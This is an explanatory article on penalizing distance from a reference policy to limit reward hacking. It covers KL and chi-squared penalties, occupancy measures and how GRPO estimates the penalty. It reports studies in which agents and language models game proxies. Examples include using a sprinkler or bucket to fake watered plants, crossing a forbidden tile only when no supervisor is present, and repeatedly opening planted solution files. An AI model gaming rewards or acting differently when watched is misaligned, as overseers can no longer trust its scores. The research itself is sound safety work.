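# Regularizing toward a reference in action space, state space or outcome space to limit reward hacking

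## Reward hacking and three ways to measure distance from a reference

In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Designers write the reward by hand or fit it to examples of human judgement, and it seldom captures everything they want. An agent that optimizes an imperfect reward hard enough may find ways to increase it that spoil the task, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. One family of defences compares the agent with a trusted pattern of behaviour, the reference, and subtracts a penalty from the reward when the agent strays from it. Adding such a penalty to a training objective is a form of regularization.

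### The tomato garden

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small worlds in which such failures are easy to see. A gridworld is a board of cells, at most ten by ten in this paper, on which the agent moves one cell at a time. At every step the world is in some state (where the agent stands, which plants are wet), the agent takes an action (left, right, up or down), and the world moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

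In the tomato-watering gridworld, the agent waters a plant by walking onto its cell. Each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, and the agent earns reward for the number of plants that look watered. One cell holds a bucket. If the agent steps there, it puts the bucket over its head and every plant looks watered to it.

Leike and colleagues also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, which counts the plants that are actually watered. This hidden count is the true reward, which is what the designers want and usually cannot measure during training. The visible count is the proxy reward, the imperfect score that training optimizes. When Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms in this garden for a million steps each, both learned to earn high proxy reward by altering their own observations but did badly on the true reward.

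The test can look unfair, as Leike and colleagues acknowledge, because nothing the agent observes shows that using the bucket is cheating. As far as the agent can tell, that cell might hold an ingenious solution, such as the switch for a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. The agent needs more evidence of what its designers meant, and a policy they already trust can provide it. This is the reference policy, sometimes called the base policy.

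In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) added a reference policy to the garden and replaced the bucket with a sprinkler cell at the end of a narrow hallway. An agent standing in that cell perceives all the tomatoes as watered but earns no true reward for it. They created the reference policy by training a policy on the true reward and then making it act at random 10% of the time, to leave room for improvement. Designers outside a simulation have no true reward to train on, so they must find a reference elsewhere, for instance in recordings of people doing the task.

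### Return and the occupancy measure

An agent's success depends on the rewards of a whole run, and reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The return of a policy π under a reward R is the expected discounted sum:

J(π, R) = (1 − γ) × E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

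Here E means the average over all the runs the policy might produce, and R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The factor (1 − γ) keeps the return on the same scale as the reward for a single step, so an agent that receives a reward of 5 at every step has a return of 5.

There is another way to add up the same sum. Instead of going through a run step by step, one can gather all the moments at which the agent is in a given state s and takes a given action a, and ask how often that happens, with later steps discounted:

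μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(state s and action a at step t)

This is the policy's occupancy measure. Its entries add up to one, so it is a probability distribution over state-action pairs, and the return is simply the average reward under it:

J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) × R(s, a)

An invented garden of ten plants illustrates this. For simplicity, the robot is always in one of three situations, and its action does not affect the reward.

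| Situation | Plants that look watered (proxy reward) | Plants that are watered (true reward) | Reference policy's share of time | Trained policy's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tending, most plants wet | 8 | 8 | 60% | 5% |
| Tending, many plants dry | 4 | 4 | 39% | 5% |
| Standing in the sprinkler | 10 | 2 | 1% | 90% |

The reference policy's proxy return is 0.60 × 8 + 0.39 × 4 + 0.01 × 10 = 6.46, and its true return, computed the same way from the true rewards, is 6.38. The trained policy's proxy return is 9.6 and its true return is 2.4. The two policies differ only in the last two columns.

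### When optimizing a proxy counts as hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy's expected return can never lower the expected true return. Almost no proxy meets this condition. Both returns are weighted sums over the same occupancy measure, and unless the two sets of weights point in the same direction, some change in how much time the policy spends in each state raises one sum and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues found that, over the set of all policies that may randomize, a proxy is unhackable only if it is a rescaled copy of the true reward or if one of the two rewards is constant. A designer who had a rescaled copy of the true reward would not need a proxy, so practically every reward in use is hackable by this standard, and the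 label does not separate good proxies from bad ones.

Laidlaw and colleagues use a reference policy to meet two further requirements for a definition of reward hacking. The definition should exclude scores that were never sensible proxies. An agent that maximizes the negative of the true reward does terrible things, but nobody would say that it had hacked the reward. The definition should also set a level of true reward below which the result counts as a failure, because a mediocre outcome is not a hack.

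Their starting point is how designers come up with proxies. A traffic engineer who wants short commutes may reward average speed, because in ordinary traffic the two go together. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Write R̃ for the proxy reward, R for the true reward, m̃ and m for their averages under the reference policy's occupancy measure, and σ̃ and σ for their standard deviations under it. The correlation is

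r = E[(R̃ − m̃)/σ̃ × (R − m)/σ]

where the average again runs over the reference policy's occupancy measure. The proxy qualifies if r is greater than zero. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

The invented garden meets both conditions. Weighted by the time the reference policy spends in each place, the correlation is about 0.92, because the robot spends 99% of its time where the two counts agree. Weighted by the trained policy's time, it is about −0.57. Optimization moved the robot to the one place where the counts disagree, and the true return fell from 6.38 to 2.4. In the actual sprinkler gridworld, Laidlaw and colleagues report a fall from 5.86 to 2.35 when they trained on the proxy with no penalty.

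The definition covers learned rewards as well as handwritten ones. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) build a training method on it in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*.

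The definition still has awkward consequences. Designers can't compute r exactly without the true reward, so they have to estimate or assume it. Whether a policy counts as reward hacking also depends on how good the reference policy is. A robot that spends 80% of its time among well-watered plants and 20% in the sprinkler is plainly exploiting the loophole, but its true return is 6.8, above the reference policy's 6.38, so under the definition it is not hacking.

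*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a different threshold, which separates benefit from detriment by the value the designers would get if they deployed no agent at all. The paper objects to the common practice of comparing a policy with the best possible one, since a policy can fall well short of the best and still do good. An untended tomato garden dries out, so the trained robot, with its true return of 2.4, is probably better than no robot even though it hacks relative to the reference. "Reward hacking" in the strict sense therefore means doing worse than a policy that was already available, which may or may not be harmful.

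### KL and chi-squared divergence

Liu and colleagues show formally that if the reference policy never visits a state-action pair, requiring the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy places no limit on the true reward there, which could be arbitrarily low. The further a policy moves from the reference, the weaker this correlation is as evidence that the proxy is reliable. This is the argument for penalizing distance, which Laidlaw and colleagues formalize in a theorem about how much true reward a policy can lose.

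To charge for distance one needs a number for it. Most of the methods use one of two, and both compare a distribution P (the trained policy's) with a distribution Q (the reference policy's):

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] − 1

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the probability ratio P/Q. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The chi-squared divergence is the average of the ratio itself, also under P, minus one. Both are zero when P and Q are the same, and both are infinite if P gives positive probability to something that has zero probability under Q.

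They differ even when there are only two outcomes. Suppose the robot is either in the sprinkler or somewhere else, and the reference policy spends 1% of its time in the sprinkler.

| Trained policy's share of time in the sprinkler | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 24.3 |
| 90% | 3.82 | 80.0 |

For the last row, the KL sum is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.99), or 4.05 − 0.23. If the reference policy had spent only 0.1% of its time in the sprinkler, the KL divergence for the same trained policy would rise by about two nats, to 5.89, while the chi-squared divergence would rise tenfold, to 809. The chi-squared penalty grows far more than the KL penalty when a policy makes a rare event common, and hacks often do this.

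### What the penalties charge for

With a few variations, the methods train the agent on one quantity:

proxy reward − coefficient × penalty

What differs is the penalty.

- An action-space penalty charges for choosing actions, or words in the case of a language model, with different probabilities from the reference policy.
- A state-space penalty charges for visiting states with different frequencies from the reference policy.
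- An outcome-space penalty charges for changing what the agent could still achieve afterwards.
- A conservative penalty lowers the estimated value of options that the available data hardly support.

The action-space version is the most familiar because of its use in language models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to write summaries that people would prefer. Their proxy reward was the score from a reward model, a network that predicts which of two summaries a person would choose. They subtracted a penalty from this score, equal to a coefficient times the logarithm of the ratio of the summary's probability under the model in training to its probability under the original model, which had learned from human-written examples. One purpose of the penalty was to keep the summaries close to those the reward model had been trained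 on. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this as the typical form.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures distance in outcome space using attainable utility, the best return the agent could still get from its current state on a goal other than its own. The penalty adds up how much an action changes attainable utility across a set of such goals, compared with doing nothing for one step. Because the reference is inaction, the method does not need a trusted policy.

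These measures can give very different results for the same behaviour. A robot that moves into the sprinkler and stays there greatly changes its state frequencies but hardly changes what it could still achieve, since it can leave at any time and go back to the plants. The size of an action-space penalty depends on how unlikely the reference policy was to make each of the moves that bring the robot to the sprinkler and keep it there.

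The coefficient sets how heavily distance from the reference counts against proxy reward. At zero, the agent optimizes the proxy alone, and as the coefficient grows, its best policy approaches the reference policy. If the robot in the invented garden could divide its time freely among the three situations, under a state-space KL penalty, its best share for each would be proportional to the reference policy's share times e raised to the power (proxy reward ÷ coefficient). With a coefficient of 1, it spends about 11% of its time in the sprinkler and nearly all the rest among well-watered plants, for a true return of 7.3, better than the reference policy's 6.38. A coefficient of 0.5 permits the hack. The robot then spends 48% of its time in the sprinkler, and its true return drops to 5.1, below the reference policy's.

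### Why the conservative penalty differs in kind

The conservative penalty has the same general form but was designed for a different problem. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot try actions itself. It has to estimate each action's value, meaning the long-run reward that will follow from it, and these estimates can be badly wrong for actions that rarely appear in the recordings. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick actions whose values are overestimated. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that an agent in ordinary training would correct such an error by taking the action and observing its actual value. The paper's method instead lowers the estimates during training, so that the value it computes for a policy does not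 exceed the policy's true value.

"Really" in that sentence refers to the reward in the recordings, which the method assumes is correct. If that reward is wrong, trying the action out doesn't expose the error, because a robot that tests the sprinkler does get a reward of 10 at every step, as estimated. Kumar and colleagues show that the coefficient their guarantee requires shrinks towards zero as the data grow, but more data doesn't narrow the gap between looking watered and being watered. Laidlaw and colleagues also distinguish too little data from a misspecified reward, and leave open whether offline methods might prevent reward hacking anyway. In the garden, a conservative penalty may well keep the robot away from the sprinkler if the recordings contain few visits to it, but thousands of recorded visits would remove that protection.

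## Identifying the hack to be stopped and choosing the reference

Before adding a penalty, designers need to know what sort of hack it has to stop, because each penalty measures change in only one space (action, state or outcome). They also need to choose the reference behaviour from which to measure that change, since this affects which hacks the penalty can detect. For example, stopping dead on a highway on-ramp differs clearly from recorded human driving, but not from the behaviour of a fleet of cars that already does it.

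### Where a hack shows

Hacks fall into five kinds, according to where they depart from the reference, if they depart from it at all.

1. The agent takes actions that the reference would hardly ever take. Laidlaw and colleagues trained simulated self-driving cars to merge from an on-ramp onto a highway, with the average speed of all vehicles as the proxy reward. A car learned to stop on the ramp and stay there. Highway traffic sped along without having to let anyone in, while the drivers behind the stopped car waited indefinitely.
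2. Each action looks ordinary, but the actions add up to unusual states. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the true reward was the patient's health and the proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the reference at each step left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.
3. The agent does lasting damage to what can still be done. In a gridworld from Leike and colleagues, a box blocks the way to a goal. The shorter route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, and a longer one pushes it aside so that the agent could still move it back. The proxy reward ignores the box. DeepMind (2017) reported that both of the learning algorithms it tested there took irreversible actions.
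4. A learned model overrates options that nobody has tested. Laidlaw and colleagues optimized a language model against a small reward model and used a much larger one as the true reward. Without a penalty, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. Language models under this kind of pressure end up writing nonsense that the reward model scores highly.
5. The reference already commits the hack. GPT-5-mini, a capable language model, regularly walks across a forbidden tile in one of the gridworlds described below. A penalty for straying from GPT-5-mini would charge nothing for this.

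The kinds of hack overlap. A car parked on a ramp is in an unusual state and got there by an unusual action, and nonsense is made of improbable words. To classify a suspected hack, designers can let an agent optimize the proxy in simulation with no penalty and study what it does. They can compute how probable each action was under the reference, compare how much time the agent and the reference spend in each state, check whether the agent could undo what it did, and look for similar cases in the reward model's training data. They should also run the reference on the task. Someone still has to recognize the behaviour as a hack, and this procedure reveals only the hacks that the agent found in one training run.

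### Quality and coverage

A reference must earn a decent true reward and must, at least occasionally, do whatever the improved agent will need to do. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, with a suitable state-space penalty, a policy that beats the reference on proxy reward minus penalty also beats it on true reward. This guarantee applies only to policies that visit no state-action pairs beyond those the reference visits, so it doesn't cover any improvement that requires visiting other pairs.

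| Reference | What it assumes about quality | What it assumes about coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | The examples show good work, and the model learned from them well | The examples resemble the tasks the agent will face |
| Demonstrations | The demonstrators are good at the task | The recordings include the situations the agent will reach |
| Hand-written controller | The rules give acceptable results | The rules apply everywhere and allow some variation |
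| Earlier checkpoint | The saved copy was competent and had not begun to hack | It still tries the alternatives that improvement needs |
| Doing nothing | Inaction is harmless | Designers can predict what would happen without the agent |

The usual reference for a chatbot is a supervised model. It gives every token (a word or piece of a word) some probability, so in theory it covers every output, although the probability it gives to a very strange sentence may mean little.

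When designers have demonstrations, they usually train a policy to copy the recorded choices, which is called behaviour cloning. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses this approach assuming that the demonstrator's return is close to the best possible. This must be the true return, because a demonstrator who excelled at a hackable proxy would be demonstrating the hack. The analysis also requires every action to have a minimum probability, so that the KL divergence stays finite. Demonstrators who always make the same choice in the same situation give every other action zero probability, so the clone has to be a smoothed version of them.

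Hand-written controllers need no recordings, and designers can inspect their rules. For the traffic simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues started from a standard formula for human driving. For insulin, they started from a PID controller, which sets each dose from the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. For a simulated pandemic, in which the agent sets the level of lockdown, they combined hand-written strategies with ones that governments had used. In all three cases, they trained a clone on the resulting behaviour and used the clone as the reference.

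| Environment | True reward of the reference | After training on the proxy, no penalty | After training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |

None of these references is close to the best achievable result, but all are far better than the hacks. A mediocre reference can therefore be useful, but if it is too poor, no coefficient will both stop the hack and leave room to improve.

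An earlier checkpoint, meaning a saved copy of the agent, is easy to obtain, but its safety as a reference depends on when designers saved it. If they keep replacing the reference with a more recent copy, the agent can move only a short distance from each one and still end up arbitrarily far from the first.

Leike and colleagues point out that doing nothing works badly as a reference when the result of inaction is bad, even though it looks like the most cautious choice. In the tomato garden, for instance, watering the plants counts as a change from the reference, so the agent may neglect the task, or complete it and then undo the result to match what would have happened without it. They suggest measuring change from a past state that people consider desirable, such as the starting state, but leave the details to further research.

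### Capable models that already take the shortcut

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, give reason to check a more capable model before using it as a better reference. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds into text and had four language models play them with no training on the task. The prompt showed the grid, the agent's symbol, the four possible moves and the last four steps, but did not state a goal or describe any rewards. Each model played 100 episodes of at most 50 steps in each gridworld, spread over five random seeds.

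In the Absent Supervisor gridworld, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. The short route crosses a marked tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the grid shows whether the supervisor is there. The observed score includes a 30-point penalty for stepping on the tile only when the supervisor is present, while the hidden score includes it every time. The observed score is the proxy, and the hidden score represents the true reward.

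| Model | Absent Supervisor, observed / hidden | Tomato garden, observed / hidden | Box, observed / hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.81 / 0.41 | 10.72 / 3.64 | 37.42 / 28.52 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.09 / 13.39 | 13.26 / 3.41 | 41.18 / 34.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.49 / 5.39 | 5.01 / 5.01 | 42.40 / 34.10 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.80 / 12.30 | 7.78 / 3.78 | 32.32 / 22.82 |

GPT-5-mini's two scores in Absent Supervisor differ by 14.70 points per episode. Only unsupervised crossings create this gap, and each adds 30 points, so the model made 49 of them in 100 episodes, or about one for every episode without a supervisor. The same calculation gives between 45 and 57 crossings for the other three models. In the box gridworld, the hidden score deducts at most 10 points per episode, so Qwen3-235B-Thinking's gap of 9.5 means it left the box stuck in at least 95% of episodes.

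These figures do not show that the models meant to cheat. Çağatan and Zhao report that all four also preferred the short route when the supervisor was present, and nothing in the prompt explained the tile. Ambiguity was part of the problem. In a boat-racing gridworld, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, although Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48.42 without being told. The cause makes no difference when choosing a reference, however, because a reference policy that crosses the tile out of ignorance still leaves crossing unpenalized for any agent that stays close to it.

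Good scores can also be misleading. In a gridworld that tests whether an agent will let people switch it off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden score of 41.27, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect.

### What happened when smaller models trained on the proxy

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on the observed score. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several runs from the same starting point and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In Absent Supervisor, the hidden score of the two smallest models stayed near zero, far below their observed score. Two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 observed and 10 hidden. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden, in a run that stopped before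 fully converging.

The last pair of numbers is the most worrying, because the largest model had apparently learned to avoid the tile only when supervised. An agent that always crosses the tile loses 30 points in half of its episodes, so its observed score can't exceed 35. To reach 40, the model must have avoided the tile in most supervised episodes, and the gap of 15 points is what an agent produces by crossing whenever it is unsupervised. In the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to move back and forth over one scoring tile, which gave them an observed score of about 22 and a hidden score near zero.

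These runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 for every model and gridworld, according to the training settings, although the paper doesn't discuss it as a defence. GRPO normally computes this penalty relative to the starting model, and the starting models showed little sign of the exploit. In Absent Supervisor, their observed and hidden scores differed by at most six points. A light action-space penalty toward a fairly clean reference therefore failed to prevent the exploit. Çağatan and Zhao did not vary the coefficient, so the runs provide little evidence about heavier penalties. They also tried prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer history, finer-grained credit for individual steps and a bonus for randomness, but none removed the exploit.

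A heavier penalty would have caused another problem, because the starting models, which served as the reference, could barely do the task. The smallest averaged exactly −50 in Absent Supervisor, the score for wandering for 50 steps without reaching the goal. The trained models were not reward hacking by the strict definition, which compares a model's true reward with the reference's, because their hidden scores had risen from −50 or lower. They would all have been reward hacking relative to a reference that took the long way round and scored about 40 on both the visible and hidden rewards.

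### Hacks that repeat

An agent's earlier behaviour also affects what it does next. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a collection of text games with a mock file system. The file system contains planted opportunities to cheat, such as a file with the solution, and software records each time an agent uses one.

In one experiment, models played Wordle, a word-guessing game, in runs of ten games with full memory of the earlier ones. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 20 runs. They often needed several games to find the solution file, but a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi-K2.5 did not hack at all in this setup, but their average hack rates on the full set of 21 games were 22.7% and 19.0%. All twelve models tested on the full set hacked, and GPT-5.4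 had the lowest average rate, at 8.5%.

The repetition may partly be convenience, since a model that has found the file no longer has to look for it. Whatever the cause, it could weaken a penalty, because a language model used as the reference would be conditioned on the same history. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference opens the file in 5% of games before any hack and in 95% of games after one. The penalty for an agent that hacks in all ten games is then ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, for the first and about 0.05 nats for each of the others, 3.5 nats in total. If the reference opened the file in 5% of games regardless of history, the total would be 30 nats.

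### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that agents can similarly get high reward for a small divergence penalty even when the people the reference is modelled on are entirely trustworthy, because the reference is usually a learned imitator of those people.

Keeping an agent close to an imitator in KL divergence doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the demonstrator. Training the imitator makes KL(demonstrator‖imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(agent‖imitator) small, but neither limits KL(agent‖demonstrator). For example, if a driver never mounts the pavement and the imitator does so with 1% probability, KL(demonstrator‖imitator) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, which is an excellent fit. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero penalty, but its divergence from the driver is infinite.

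Their main theorem explains why an imitator leaves such openings and how cheaply an agent can widen them. It concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that might describe the demonstrator, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates the weights as it observes. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Choose an event that is simple to describe and has never happened.
2. Take any program that might describe the demonstrator, and build a twin that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then pursues nearly the highest possible reward.
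3. The twin is longer only by the code that describes the event, the reward and the search for a high-scoring policy.
4. Because the event has never happened, both programs fit the past equally well, and the twin keeps its share of the weight. That share halves with each extra bit of code.
5. Once the event happens, an agent can follow the twin. It pays for the switch, and the total charge stays limited however long it continues.

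If the extra code took 20 bits, the agent's total divergence from the reference over the rest of its life would be at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats. When the reward is flawed, near-maximal reward may be what the designers fear. More training data hardly helps. As data accumulates, more of the simple events have already occurred, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

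They also show that total variation distance, another common measure, would do worse than KL even with a perfect copy of the demonstrator. They do not analyse chi-squared divergence, but for the same 20-bit switch, the maximum chi-squared penalty would be about a million, compared with 14 for KL.

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, as the reference for an agent playing a teacher. Mixtral also played the student, and the agent earned reward when a second model rated the student's replies as positive in tone. They had trouble tuning an ordinary penalty, so they limited the agent's divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward each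 time. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies, after which staying silent added little. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred Mixtral's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

A policy within 10 nats of the reference can routinely do something that the reference does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers' conversations looks like the agent's, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the model imitating them. With the same total divergence budget, longer conversations contained at least as large a share of empty replies, so they advise developers to monitor total divergence rather than divergence per token.

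The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with only a small KL divergence, steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show. It leaves other parts of the argument untested. Silence was a simple policy, but this doesn't show that high-reward policies generally are, and the set-up included no specially designed novel event. Mixtral is also not the idealized imitator of the theorem. The theorem puts an upper bound on the KL divergence needed for a switch, but it doesn't give a value for a real model, whose equivalent of the extra code might take far more than 20 bits. The argument is a good reason not to treat a small KL divergence as proof of safe behaviour, but it does not show that every KL budget fails.

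Methods that build the reference policy from demonstrations give every action a minimum probability so that the KL divergence stays finite. A probability of zero would sometimes be safer, because the penalty for taking the action would then be infinite. A hand-written controller can assign zero probability to an action, but a smoothed clone of the controller gives that action a positive probability.

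Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps every hypothesis about the demonstrator that still has substantial weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true demonstrator is among these hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A KL limit measured from the imitator is then at least as strict as one measured from the demonstrator. When the hypotheses disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent stops and asks a person for help. People must therefore be available, although the requests become rarer over time. Cohen and colleagues could not test the imitator because nobody yet knows how to compute it for a realistic model. An ensemble of ordinary models might approximate it, but the researchers hesitate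 to recommend one where a mistake could be catastrophic.

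## Penalizing unusual actions: the KL penalty on tokens

The easiest way to compare an agent with a reference policy is to compare their choices of actions. This is especially simple for language models because their actions are tokens. The model in training and the reference model both compute a probability for every possible next token, so the comparison takes only one extra pass through the reference model. When a chatbot answers a single prompt, the whole answer can count as one action, and an action-space penalty is then equivalent to a state-space penalty. The two penalties can differ greatly for agents that act over many steps.

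### From a sampled response to an update

Training with the penalty repeats six steps.

1. The model in training writes a response to a prompt.
2. The proxy, usually a reward model or an automatic check, scores the complete response.
3. For each token, the training code divides the token's probability under the model in training by its probability under the reference, both given the prompt and the tokens so far, and takes the logarithm.
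4. The code adds up these log-ratios. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the sum is the log-ratio for the whole response.
5. It multiplies the sum by the coefficient and subtracts the result from the proxy reward.
6. It updates the model so that responses with above-average totals become more probable and the others less probable.

Suppose a response has three tokens. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, and the model being trained gives them 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. The log-ratios are 0.18, 1.10 and 0, which add up to 1.28. If the proxy reward is 2 and the penalty coefficient is 0.1, the reward after the penalty is 2 − 0.1 × 1.28 ≈ 1.87.

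The sum for one response can be negative, since the model sometimes writes a response that the reference was more likely to produce. Its average over everything the model might write is the KL divergence, which is never negative. Computing that average exactly would require covering every possible response, so in practice training estimates it from samples.

### The best policy under the penalty

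For a given prompt, write R(y) for the proxy reward of response y, π₀(y) for its probability under the reference, π(y) for its probability under the model in training, and β for the coefficient. The aim is to maximize

Σ π(y) × R(y) − β × Σ π(y) × ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The best policy has the same form as the robot's best division of time in the invented garden:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives R(y) = β × ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β × ln Z. Putting this into the objective makes π₀ cancel and leaves

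β × ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so no policy does better than π*.

The best policy is therefore the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted by proxy reward. If one response's proxy reward is β higher than another's, its odds against the other grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. Two responses with the same proxy reward keep their old odds, and a response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero. Because the true reward does not appear in the formula, a hack whose proxy reward is one point too high gets the same boost as a response that is really one point better.

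### What a rare hack costs

Suppose the reference produces a certain hack in one response out of 10,000. Designers who read a few hundred responses would probably miss it, but training may well sample it. The recipe in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) samples eight responses to each of 32 prompts per update. At that rate, the hack would appear about once every 39 updates, and training could reinforce it each time.

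| Change in probability | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary phrase, from 20% to 40% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| The hack, from 1 in 10,000 to a coin flip | 3.9 | 2,499 |
| The hack, from 1 in 10,000 to certainty | 9.2 | 9,999 |

For the coin flip, the KL sum is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.0001) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9999), or 4.26 − 0.35.

Whether the best policy hacks despite this penalty depends on the hack's advantage, which is how much more proxy reward it earns than ordinary responses do. Under the reference, the odds of the hack are 1 to 9,999, and the KL formula multiplies them by e^(advantage/β). The odds become even when the advantage reaches 9.2β. The hack's frequency changes abruptly with β. If the advantage is one point, the hack makes up 1.5% of responses at β = 0.2 and 69% at β = 0.1.

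With a chi-squared penalty, the advantage would have to reach 9,999 times the coefficient before the best policy hacked half the time. To limit a hack with a one-point advantage to half the time, designers would need a coefficient of about 0.11 for KL but only 0.0001 for chi-squared. At these settings, doubling the probability of the ordinary phrase adds a penalty of 0.011 points under KL and 0.000025 under chi-squared. The practical argument for chi-squared is that a coefficient small enough to barely penalize ordinary improvements can still heavily penalize a rare hack.

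### In the reward or in the loss

Step 5 above puts the penalty in the reward, where it changes how strongly an update reinforces each response. The alternative, which GRPO made popular, is to put the penalty in the loss, the quantity that training reduces using its gradient (the direction of parameter change that increases it fastest). The code then differentiates the penalty formula directly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the penalty has different effects in the reward and in the loss.

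They studied two ways to estimate the divergence from a sampled token. K1 is the log-ratio, and K3 is r − 1 − ln r, where r is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the model in training. Both average to the KL divergence, and K3 varies less from sample to sample, but their gradients do not always average to the gradient of the KL divergence.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
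|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | That of the reversed divergence, KL(reference‖trained), token by token | Stable |

Using K1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty on average, because probabilities add up to one, so raising some lowers others and the effects cancel. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with each version. Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward gave better results. With Qwen and a coefficient of 0.05, its accuracy was 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college science questions. The tests did not measure resistance to reward hacking.

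The difference also matters for hacking. *iGRPO* (2026), a method for training reasoning models that keeps the GRPO penalty, gives the penalty's gradient, which pushes a sampled token's probability down with a strength of β × (1 − r). The strength is 0.9β if training has made the token 10 times as probable as it was under the reference, and only 0.9999β if training has made it 10,000 times as probable. With K1 in the reward, the strengths are 2.3β and 9.2β.

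If we treat the rare hack as a single choice, the GRPO version lets the policy hack half the time once the hack's advantage reaches about 2β, compared with 9.2β when K1 is in the reward. But the GRPO version makes it harder for the policy to abandon ordinary behaviour altogether, since hacking 99% of the time takes an advantage of about 100β, compared with 13.8β for K1 in the reward. Two training runs that report the same KL coefficient may therefore have quite different protection against reward hacking.

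### KL and chi-squared on a chatbot

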